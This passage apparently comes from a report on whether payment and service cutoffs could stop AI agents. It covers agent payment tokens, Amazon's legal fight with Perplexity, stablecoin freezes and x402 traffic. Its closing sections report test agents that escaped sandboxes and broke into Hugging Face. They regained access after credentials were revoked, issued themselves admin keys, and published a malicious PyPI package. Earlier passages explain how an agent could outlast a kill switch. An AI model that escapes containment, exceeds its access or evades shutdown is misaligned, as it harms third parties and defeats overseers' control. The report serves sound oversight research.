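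Hughes imagined an agent that retries a failed request all night and runs up $400 in charges on a $5 task. A $100 limit would cut this loss to $100 if one provider made all the charges. It would not stop an agent from buying the wrong domain for $10. The limit also doesn't protect anyone from the owner, who can raise it with one command.

### Payment tokens from Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Google

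Stripe's token gives one seller permission to charge a payment method that the buyer has stored. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum amount and the expiry date, and can revoke the token at any time, after which the seller can't use it to take payments. "Agent" here includes the application that collects the buyer's payment details, which may belong to a different company from the AI model. This contradicts Digital Commerce 360 (2026), which reported that sellers set the limits and revoke the tokens. The first token also creates an agreement between the agent and the seller, which either can end (Stripe, 2026).

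In April 2025, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token made for use by an agent, extending the system that lets people pay with a card stored in a phone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, defines signed records of what the user asked an agent to buy. Users can approve the exact basket if they are present, or sign instructions in advance with conditions such as a maximum price.

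| Scheme | What it creates | Limits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's payment token | Permission for one seller to charge a stored payment method | Amount, currency and expiry date | The agent or app that issued it |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A token in place of the card number | Spending limits and conditions set by the cardholder | The cardholder, the issuing bank or Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A token linked to a registered agent | The purchases the cardholder has agreed to | The cardholder, the issuing bank or Mastercard |
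| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | A signed record of the user's instructions | Price, conditions and expiry date | The bank or wallet company that would make the payment |

Visa and Mastercard may be able to stop an agent at every shop that takes their cards, because every payment crosses their networks. Revoking one Stripe token affects one seller. In all four schemes, revocation prevents later payments but does not undo earlier purchases.

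### One agent with five suppliers

Suppose a camera dealer has an agent that runs a price-alert site. The agent's program runs on a computer in the dealer's office, and it sends each decision to an AI model hosted by another company. The dealer is unreachable and somebody else wants to stop the agent. On that day, its five suppliers stand as follows (all figures are invented):

| Service | Payment | Runs out in | What the agent then loses |
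|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | $20 a month | 5 days | The website |
| Database | $25 a month | 12 days | Its saved prices and customer list |
| Email sending | $15 a month | 26 days | Its alerts to customers |
| AI model | $90 prepaid, used at $3 a day | 30 days | Its ability to decide anything |
| Domain name | $12 a year | 300 days | The site's address |

If each supplier stops on the day a payment fails, a payment cutoff takes 30 days to stop the agent. In practice it could take longer, because many companies retry a failed payment and give customers some days to fix it. Much faster cutoffs exist, but they depend on who acts:

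| Action | What stops that day | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking all the payment tokens | Renewals, top-ups and new purchases that use them | Each service until its paid period or balance runs out |
| Suspending the dealer's Stripe account | New accounts and purchases through Stripe | Services already paid for, whose providers issued the keys |
| Closing the hosting, database or email account | That service | The agent and its other services |
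| Closing the AI model account | The agent's decisions | The website, and any emails already scheduled |
| Suspending the domain name | Visits to the site by name, and email to that address | The server, the agent and its outgoing requests |

Since each Stripe token works for only one supplier, revoking a single token would stop only one of the five from charging. Stopping them all would require revoking every token or acting through Stripe or the dealer's bank. Stripe's terms allow it to suspend a user at any time, for any reason or none, but don't specify what happens to tokens that suppliers already hold. If those tokens kept working, the subscriptions would renew despite the suspension.

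A prepaid balance gives the agent time to look for other money or another supplier. The agent could also make the balance last longer by working less, so that $90 would last 90 days at $1 a day. It can still save under a monthly spending limit, which restricts how fast it can spend but not how much credit it can hold. Under a $100 limit, an agent that uses $30 of model time a month could save the other $70, enough for 70 more days at the same rate, if the provider let the balance build up. Daytona, which rents isolated computers to agents, offers automatic top-ups through Stripe.

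Daytona says that when an owner replaces an access key, it issues a new one and revokes the old one. This stops a thief who has copied the old key, but an agent still signed in to Stripe's tool could fetch the new key with the same command the owner uses. The owner therefore has to end the agent's access to Stripe before replacing the key. Some providers also issue a refresh token, which software exchanges for a new access key when the old one expires. Kernel gives new accounts both, so revoking the access key alone might stop an agent for only a few seconds.

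Removing a service with Stripe's tool shuts it down at the provider, but the link between the Stripe and provider accounts stays until the owner removes it separately. If Stripe suspended the dealer, she might lose this tool and have to visit five dashboards to close the services her agent had opened. InfoQ quotes a commenter who recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service, and that customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io.

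Several companies in Stripe's catalogue sell domain names, so losing one seller would barely delay an agent. But they all rely on the same Stripe sign-in, and an agent that loses it can no longer open new accounts with any of them through the catalogue. A person could still sign up with each company directly, while an agent acting alone might fail at a sign-up page designed to keep software out. Stripe is therefore harder to replace for an agent acting alone than for its owner, at least until other platforms offer the same service.

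### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

A shop can refuse an AI agent even when the agent's owner has an account and a valid card. Amazon has tried to do this since 2025, when the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders.

Amazon says it told Perplexity that AI agents in Amazon's store must identify themselves and that Perplexity's Comet browser was not allowed there. Amazon's complaint, which PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarizes, alleges that a Perplexity executive replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", although the company marketed it that way. Amazon installed a technical block on 19 August 2025, and the complaint says Perplexity got around it within 24 hours by updating Comet.

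Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent on Amazon's site while the case continued, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without permission.

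The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August 2026 because of how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, according to the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

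The ruling covers only access under the hacking law, on the facts the court had, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. In a footnote, the court says that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented below McCarthy's post, pointed out that this leaves users exposed, since Amazon might now pursue the customers who send the agents. Amazon would lose sales by doing so, which gives it a reason to prefer suing Perplexity.

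Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later it began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and that Muse users saw a notice accusing an unauthorized agent of breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon blocked Muse even though both companies had joined the technical council of a Google-led standard for shopping by agents that April (PPC Land, 2026), so a common standard doesn't oblige a shop to accept every agent that might use it.

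On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees' actions, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling relied on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so it would apply less well to the mobile version if that version did more of its work on Perplexity's servers.

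Amazon can block an agent only from its own store. Perplexity could stop Comet's assistant everywhere at once, because the assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers. The quickest way to stop an agent is therefore through the company that runs it, if that company is willing.

### Denton's five controls

Denton's argument that withdrawing financial access could work as a kill switch comes with a set of proposed regulations. He works in the Bank of England's payments operations, though the staff blog doesn't speak for the Bank. He would create a two-tier financial system that restricts agents' spending while leaving people's own payments alone. Companies have already built something close to each control:

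| Denton's control | Closest existing arrangement | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of wallets that agents control | Mastercard's registration of agents | Agents outside the scheme can ignore it |
| Stricter management of the interfaces through which software uses services | Access keys that providers can replace | Each provider sets its own rules |
| Limits on the purpose, number or value of payments | Stripe's monthly limits | The owner can raise them |
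| Flagging unusual payments for review | Risk scores that Stripe gives sellers | The seller decides what to do |
| Powers, ready in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations | Stripe's right to suspend users | Stripe alone decides when to use it |

Existing controls mainly protect owners from their agents and sellers from fraud. Denton wants to protect everyone else, including from agents whose owners approve of their actions, which limits set by owners can't do.

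Denton argues that payments suit this purpose because they are measurable, pass through a few large companies, and are easy to observe and block. Governments regulate advanced chips for similar reasons, but chip controls mostly affect the training of AI models, whereas payment controls could restrict a model that is already in use. Payment controls are also easy to relax, and Denton suggests scaling them down if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated. He calls the approach "reversible unhobbling", meaning that people give AI systems useful tools that they can later take back.

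The camera dealer's agent could run for 30 days after its last payment, which is a problem for the kill-switch idea. To stop it the same day, Denton's fifth control would have to reach the agent's suppliers as well as the companies that move its money. He accepts that agents could hold cryptocurrency outside ordinary payment companies, but expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become chokepoints too.

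### Telling agents from people

Denton's first control depends on knowing which wallets agents control, and so on what counts as an agent. He uses a 2023 definition by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, which treats systems as agentic to the degree that they pursue goals without detailed instructions, act without a person in between, behave as if designed for an objective, and plan over time. A definition by degree suits research, but a register needs a line between agents and everything else. Stripe's broad definition covers any automated technology that acts even semi-independently for someone in a transaction, which could include a script that reorders printer ink. If the line is vague, companies will argue about which side they are on, as Perplexity allegedly did when it denied that Comet was agentic.

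Payment companies can recognize an agent that uses a token made for agents. In October 2025, Cloudflare began working with Visa and Mastercard on cryptographic authentication for shopping agents, PPC Land reports. In such a system, an agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature proves that a request came from a particular agent, but an unsigned request could come from a person or an agent.

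An agent that types its owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page leaves a payment record much like the owner's, so sellers and payment companies have to guess whether a person or an agent made the payment. Stripe's payment tokens may come with risk details, including the likelihood that a bot is using the payment method and a recommendation to block the payment or continue. That likelihood would be of little use for picking out bad agents in a shop where most customers send agents.

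Amazon detected some of the people using Muse, though it says the agent doesn't identify itself. A large shop can study how thousands of visitors browse and click, while a card network receives only the payment. Agents can also get help from people. In a 2023 test that Denton mentions, the AI model GPT-4, with help from researchers, got a worker on the job site Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

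In 2025, Chan and other colleagues proposed a more general solution called agent infrastructure. It consists of technical systems outside the agent that link actions to the agent and the people responsible for it, influence how it deals with others, and help detect and undo harm. One part is an identifier for each agent, like a registration number. A service could use it to learn who runs the agent, what the agent is allowed to do, whether anyone has certified it, and whether it has caused trouble before.

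An identifier for each agent would fix a weakness in the April protocol, where a provider sees only the owner. If the camera dealer ran ten agents and one misbehaved, a provider could refuse that one and keep serving the others, and a bank could refuse only that agent's payments. A warning about one agent could also reach every company that dealt with it, whereas five suppliers dealing with the same agent currently see five separate customers.

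An agent, or an owner with something to hide, can leave out the agent's identifier. Identifiers help only if services refuse automated customers that don't have one. To do that, services have to detect those customers, which is the problem identifiers were meant to solve. Shops also have a commercial reason to accept a sale without asking. Identifiers could work well for agents that need special access, such as an account opened without a sign-up page, because the provider can require one before granting it. They would be much weaker in an ordinary shop, where an agent can use the same page as everyone else.

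A strict system would also reduce privacy. An identifier tied to an owner's legal name would let companies, or a government with power over them, link the owner's purchases across different agents. A central register of agents would therefore produce what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

### Who would give the order

Denton suggests several possible authorities. A central bank could hold emergency powers where agents threaten financial stability, consumer regulators could supervise wallet registration, and industry bodies could set standards for software interfaces. He also considers a new authority for agents. Each could act only on problems within its remit, and the camera dealer's agent might fall outside all of them. If it began harassing customers by email, a central bank would have no reason to intervene.

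An order would also need a target, and sanctions and court orders normally name a person, company or property. The appeals court treated Comet's assistant as a tool, and Stripe's terms make an agent's transactions legally binding on its owner, so an order to stop an agent would probably name the owner. If the agent has no separate wallet or identifier, a payment company would have to block the owner's purchases too. Denton's two-tier system avoids this for owners who register their agents' wallets, but owners who mean to misuse an agent have the least reason to register.

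A regulator may take weeks to gather evidence and notify the owner, while an agent can place hundreds of orders in an hour, so speed matters as much as authority. Stripe can suspend a user without notice, and a model provider can close an account the same day, but these companies act under their own terms and for their own reasons. An official without legal power over them could ask them to act, as Sheriff Dart asked Visa and Mastercard to drop Backpage. In the United States, that could become unlawful coercion if the official made threats and the target was somebody's speech. Setting up powers in advance, as Denton proposes, would at least settle who may give the order and what evidence they need.

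### What it would cost to stop the wrong agents

Dangerous agents are probably rare among all the agents that make payments, so even an accurate detector could flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose ten million agents make payments, 100 of them are dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented and favor the detector. It would flag 99 dangerous agents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so if every flagged agent were cut off, about 99 out of 100 cutoffs would hit a harmless agent. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless agent in 100,000.

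If each wrongful cutoff costs its owner $200 in lost work, the total is $2 million, or about $20,000 for each dangerous agent stopped. That would be worth it if a dangerous agent typically did a million dollars' worth of damage, but not if most of them only overspent. In one of Denton's examples, an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the Washington Post journalist who was using it. Freezing every payment that looked like this one would do far more harm than the purchase did.

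Holding a payment and asking the owner is much cheaper. If each false alarm took $2 worth of the owner's time, the same 10,000 errors would cost $20,000. This check would have caught the egg purchase, and it resembles Denton's fourth control, which would flag unusual payments for someone to review. It wouldn't prevent harm that the owner approves of, so a system that relied on it would still need a way to overrule owners in serious cases.

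How careful the companies are also depends on who bears the losses from their mistakes. WikiLeaks' payment partner won ISK 1.2 billion from Valitor because Valitor had broken its contract. Users of Stripe Projects accept terms that let Stripe suspend them without liability and that send most disputes to private arbitration. If a court upheld those terms, the camera dealer would have little chance of recovering her losses from a mistaken cutoff, and Stripe would lose only her business. A law that required payment companies to stop dangerous agents but did not make them liable for stopping harmless ones would give them a strong reason to refuse doubtful cases. Owners would then need a quick appeal to a person who could restore the agent's access before it lost its hosting, database and customers.

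## Cryptocurrency and stablecoins: paying without a bank

The camera dealer's agent could pay only because companies had issued payment tokens or opened accounts for it. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency instead needs a private key, a long secret number that any computer can generate for free. The key produces an address that can hold coins, and whoever has the key can sign transfers from that address. The computers that keep the currency's shared ledger, or blockchain, process a transfer if the signature is valid and the address holds enough coins. They don't check who signed it or whether the signer is a person.

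Nobody has to approve the key, so nobody can revoke it. Whether anyone can stop the money depends on the kind of coin and on who actually holds the key:

| What the agent has | Who can stop its payments | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| A payment token | The app that issued it, or the owner's bank | It stays in the owner's account |
| A key to bitcoin or ether | No company | The agent can still spend it |
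| A key to a stablecoin | The company that issues the coin | It is stuck at the frozen address |
| Coins in a wallet that a company runs | That company | The company holds it |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each runs on a program that checks a list of blocked addresses and rejects transfers from them, so the issuer can freeze coins held by other people.

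### How x402 works

The most widely used way for software to pay for web services in stablecoins is x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside in 1997 for paid pages. A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a search result.
2. The site replies with code 402, a price, the address to pay and the coins it accepts.
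3. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount and repeats its request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The site delivers what the agent asked for.

The agent doesn't open an account or get an access key, and no person approves the payment. Lower fees also make small purchases practical. A card processor that charges 30 cents plus 2.9% would take about ten times the price of a three-cent purchase. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, the network fee is about a quarter of a cent.

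The foundation that looks after x402 started in July 2026 with 40 members, including the card companies Visa and Mastercard as well as Stripe and Google, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo also have a rival protocol, which lets an agent approve a spending limit once and then make many small payments under it.

### How much of the traffic is real

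The analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to Grigera Naón. Over 87% were for less than 10 cents. These figures show how often the protocol was used but are poor evidence of how much agents bought.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They traced where each paying wallet got its money and where the money went next, and sorted the payments into three groups:

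- In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop of linked wallets. These made up 54% of the value.
- In 64%, the payer and the seller belonged to the same group of linked wallets, though some money eventually left the group.
- In the remaining 15%, the money reached someone with no visible link to the payer.

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, nearly all such payments, and stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November 2025. In another case, an operator put $10,000 into 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to the operator's address. The payments totalled $415,765, about 42 times the original sum, and 98% of that total went back to the source. Faking traffic like this costs the operator almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees.

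Linked wallets don't prove deception. A company that manages wallets for many customers could fund them all from one account, and payments between them might reflect real sales recorded elsewhere. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range. They couldn't prove that the payments were fake for at most $20.3 million of the total, and only about $188,000 could be shown to have reached a seller listed in the protocol's main directory from a payer with no visible link to that seller.

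Other researchers reached similar conclusions using different methods. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing payments to self, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A scheduled script and an AI agent leave the same record, so Hodge used a loose test and a strict one to estimate the agents' share:

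| Count | Period | Total | After removing suspect traffic | Probably agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 – June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million | Not estimated |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 – September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | $0.15–1.9 million |

Hodge estimates that agents have recently spent roughly $5,000–11,000 a month. His tests count a payer as an agent only if the amounts it pays vary, so they miss any agent that keeps buying one service at one price. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on data from the analytics company Artemis, puts spending up to April 2026 at $15.0 million after removing fake and test traffic, but doesn't separate agents from scripts.

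Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure because it counted every payment with the same technical form as x402 on five blockchains in August 2026. Nearly all the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves coins between blockchains, and agents spent only about the price of a used car. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the form alone can't identify x402 payments, because other authorized USDC transfers look identical on the blockchain. On Base, Ling and colleagues found $772 million in transfers of this form, but only $44.1 million, or 6%, went through known x402 facilitators.

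### What an agent can buy with coins alone

Most of what agents buy this way is help with their own work. The largest category is access to AI models, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a summary of the Chainalysis report. It gives example prices of two cents for a question to a model and eight cents for a piece of generated code. Agents also buy computing power and automated checks for security flaws in code. Stripe and Tempo's protocol lets them buy queries from Dune, which sells blockchain data, without a Dune account.

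There are far fewer sellers than listings in the directory. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings on Base, but these used 811 payment addresses, and two publishers had produced 77% of the listings. Ling and colleagues found that only 624 of the addresses had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. When they contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still asked for payment as the protocol requires.

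The camera dealer's agent could probably have paid for its AI model in cryptocurrency. Some hosting companies and domain registrars also accept bitcoin. But a seller that accepts cryptocurrency can still refuse a customer or close an account, and ICANN's contracts require registrars to collect a domain owner's contact details however the owner pays.

An agent with only cryptocurrency mostly can't buy groceries, flights or most goods in online shops, because few of those sellers accept it. Some companies offer cards that draw on a cryptocurrency balance, but a bank issues the card and a card network carries the payment, so either can refuse it. Visa expects agents to keep using cards for purchases on a person's behalf, with stablecoins used for tiny payments between programs. This forecast suits Visa's business, but it also matches what agents have bought so far.

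### How Circle and Tether freeze coins

Circle matters most for x402, because 99.6% of the value in Hodge's data was in USDC. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1* (2026) notes that these payments depend on two trusted companies, Circle for the coin and Coinbase for the Base blockchain. TFTC considers this dependence a weakness compared with Bitcoin, but it helps anyone trying to stop an agent.

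Between 2023 and 2025, Tether blocked 7,268 addresses holding about $3.3 billion, while Circle blocked 372 holding $109 million, according to Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*. Only two to three times as much of Tether's USDT as Circle's USDC is in circulation, so size explains little of the thirtyfold difference. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, the source of the figures, attributes the difference to policy. Tether works directly with police and blockchain investigators, and can destroy frozen coins and issue new ones to victims, while Circle waits for a court order or sanctions.

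Issuers sometimes lift freezes. In 2025 Tether blocked 4,163 addresses on two blockchains and unblocked 383, according to BlockSec's *$1.26 Billion Frozen*. It destroyed $698 million of the $1.26 billion it froze that year.

Nobody appears to have published average response times for Circle or Tether. Circle can act on the day it receives an order, so most of the delay comes from getting one. Tether doesn't need an order, but several of its key-holders must approve each freeze. In May 2025, AMLBot described a case in which 44 minutes passed between the request and the freeze, and estimated that holders had moved about $78 million out during such gaps since 2017. That is small compared with the billions Tether has frozen, but an agent could make hundreds of purchases in 44 minutes.

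A freeze also applies to one address, and an owner can have many, so someone first has to connect an address to the agent. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger alarms based on value but numerous enough to constantly trigger alarms based on frequency. Monitoring designed for people's payments will handle them badly.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers in the United States to be able to freeze coins. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. Issuers must have the technical means and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. They must also obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy coins or prevent their transfer, and have the technical ability to do so. American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's coin unless that issuer can and will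 obey such orders.

An order has to come from a court or an authorized federal agency, describe the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. A regulator would therefore have to name addresses, or describe them closely enough for Circle to find them, and couldn't just tell Circle to freeze all dangerous agents. The Act sets no deadline for a freeze.

Issuers must also check their customers' identities under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. But most people get stablecoins from an exchange or another holder and never become the issuer's customers. The requirements also don't apply to bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to receive an order.

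### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Tornado Cash is a service that a government tried to block even though nobody runs it. It is a mixer, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many people's coins so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. These programs, called smart contracts, carry out transfers automatically. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up the power to change its main contracts.

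The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses the same day, GitHub removed the project's code, and its website went offline. Tether, which usually freezes funds more readily, did not freeze the addresses because no authority had asked it to.

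The contracts kept running, and people could still put ether into them. Some of the computers that add transactions to Ethereum began leaving out any that involved the listed addresses. At the peak in November 2022, by one count, nearly 80% of new blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, came through services that excluded these transactions. But Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a transaction needs only one block producer to accept it. If four in five blocks exclude a transaction, it waits about a minute on average.

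The sanctions reduced use. Chainalysis estimated that deposits fell by about two-thirds in the first month, presumably because many users feared prosecution or thought exchanges might reject their coins.

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons, but the judges held that smart contracts nobody can change, control or keep others from using are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors could still pursue the people involved, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges.

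The ruling protects very few agents, because most run on their owner's computer or a company's servers, which the owner or company can switch off. It would matter more for an agent built into contracts or computer networks that no single person controls.

### Whether agents should have cryptocurrency at all

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that AI agents with cryptocurrency could cause harm that nobody can stop. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract or reverse the payments, and investigators may struggle to find out which agent created it. The contract can keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped. An agent could also offer an automatic reward for a crime, so whoever commits it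 would not need to trust the agent to pay.

Marino and Juels accept that companies can intervene where coins are exchanged for ordinary money. Exchanges in many countries must check customers' identities and can stop suspicious transfers. But some exchanges check poorly, and no exchange is needed if the seller accepts stablecoins. Marino and Juels want developers to test AI agents before giving them coins. They also propose spending limits, off switches for contracts that agents create, and human approval for unusual stablecoin payments.

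The claim that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" fits bitcoin and ether better than the stablecoins that agents mostly use. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, as the same source acknowledges, and Tether has done so thousands of times. Most agents also depend on someone to refill their wallets. Grigera Naón reports that around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis studied received another deposit within 30 days. Whoever makes those deposits can eventually stop the agent by not sending more.

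Others, including Denton, argue that useful purchases still go through regulated companies. The figures for 2026 support this for ordinary shopping, but they are weaker evidence about a dangerous agent, which may need little money. At the camera dealer's $3 a day for an AI model, $1,100 in coins would last a year, and the agent could spend it without using an exchange. Stopping it would then depend on the companies that sell it computing power and access to models, or on a freeze if its coins were USDC and somebody had identified the address.

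## What AI agents have done with outside services, and which cutoffs would have stopped them

A company can refuse to serve an agent only if the agent tries to become a customer. Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute were testing acted against real companies and people. The agents relied on exposed passwords, badly secured servers and free accounts, and ran on computers that somebody else paid for, so a payment cutoff would have had few payments to block.

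### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test was supposed to run without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that agents had got online anyway and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

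Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They counted about 1,200 agents on a message board the agents had improvised, and about 700 that joined the attack.

The agents got into other people's accounts through those people's or others' mistakes. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Agents used another exposed credential to store files in somebody's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name. They took over a customer's insecure app on Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched much of the attack from there. They also used free public tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots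 of web pages.

No step in this chain needed a purchase. The accounts belonged to other people, so any charges would have looked to the payment company like ordinary payments from an existing customer.

The agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face to leave instructions for the machines they had taken over, so suspending the domain would have cut off Hugging Face's other users too. The group that fought the Conficker worm could block the worm's domain names because almost nobody else needed them.

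Account cutoffs were more useful, but the agents kept getting round them:

| Date in July 2026 | Who acted | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | OpenAI | Took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials for it | OpenAI resumed the tests on the 7th, and agents were online on the 8th through a different flaw |
| By the 13th | Hugging Face | Closed the service the agents had entered through and cut off their access | Activity on its systems ended |
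| 20th | OpenAI | Stopped the test, shut the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made | OpenAI found that its agents were behind the breach |
| 23rd | OpenAI | Shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack | One overlooked copy ran until the 29th |

Revoking a credential does little if the agent can make or find another. Agents used a stolen key to register devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times, often under new names, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Inside OpenAI, agents had taken a key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials, so removing one administrator account had no effect until OpenAI also replaced the key.

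Hugging Face ended the intrusion by revoking credentials, fixing the weaknesses that had let the agents in and rebuilding the affected machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside its network. Hugging Face's monitoring had detected them earlier, but the alert wasn't marked as critical and nobody paged the staff on call. The company's response may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and they don't know why.

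OpenAI could have ended the whole attack at any time, because the models ran on its own computers. It began containing the agents 12 days after they got back onto the internet on 8 July, and about a day after an alert on 19 July led to a proper investigation. Staff had traced an earlier alert, on 27 June, to the same test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some exposed credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned whose agents had carried out the attack.

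### An agent that couldn't pay for a phone number

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents had gained access to three organizations' real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all of them on 23 and 24 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

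In one of these runs, the agent tried to spend money, which no other agent described here did. The agent, running on the model Mythos 5, planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number, and its several attempts to get money for one failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't block it, opened the account and published the package.

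The agent had no money to buy the phone number, but it needed only one email provider to accept it. With a payment token, which many agents now have, it could probably have bought the number. If the token had then been revoked, the agent would have looked for a free provider, which is what it did anyway.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials taken from that company to get further into its systems. Like an app store, PyPI acted quickly and without waiting for a complaint, but removing the package couldn't undo what the installed copies had done. The same was true of the malicious skills in ClawHub.

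The other two incidents were ordinary break-ins that involved no purchase. In four runs, an older model attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and continued after concluding in its written reasoning that the company was real. A newer research model broke into a different company's application and stopped on its own when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

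### Fake identities on GitHub

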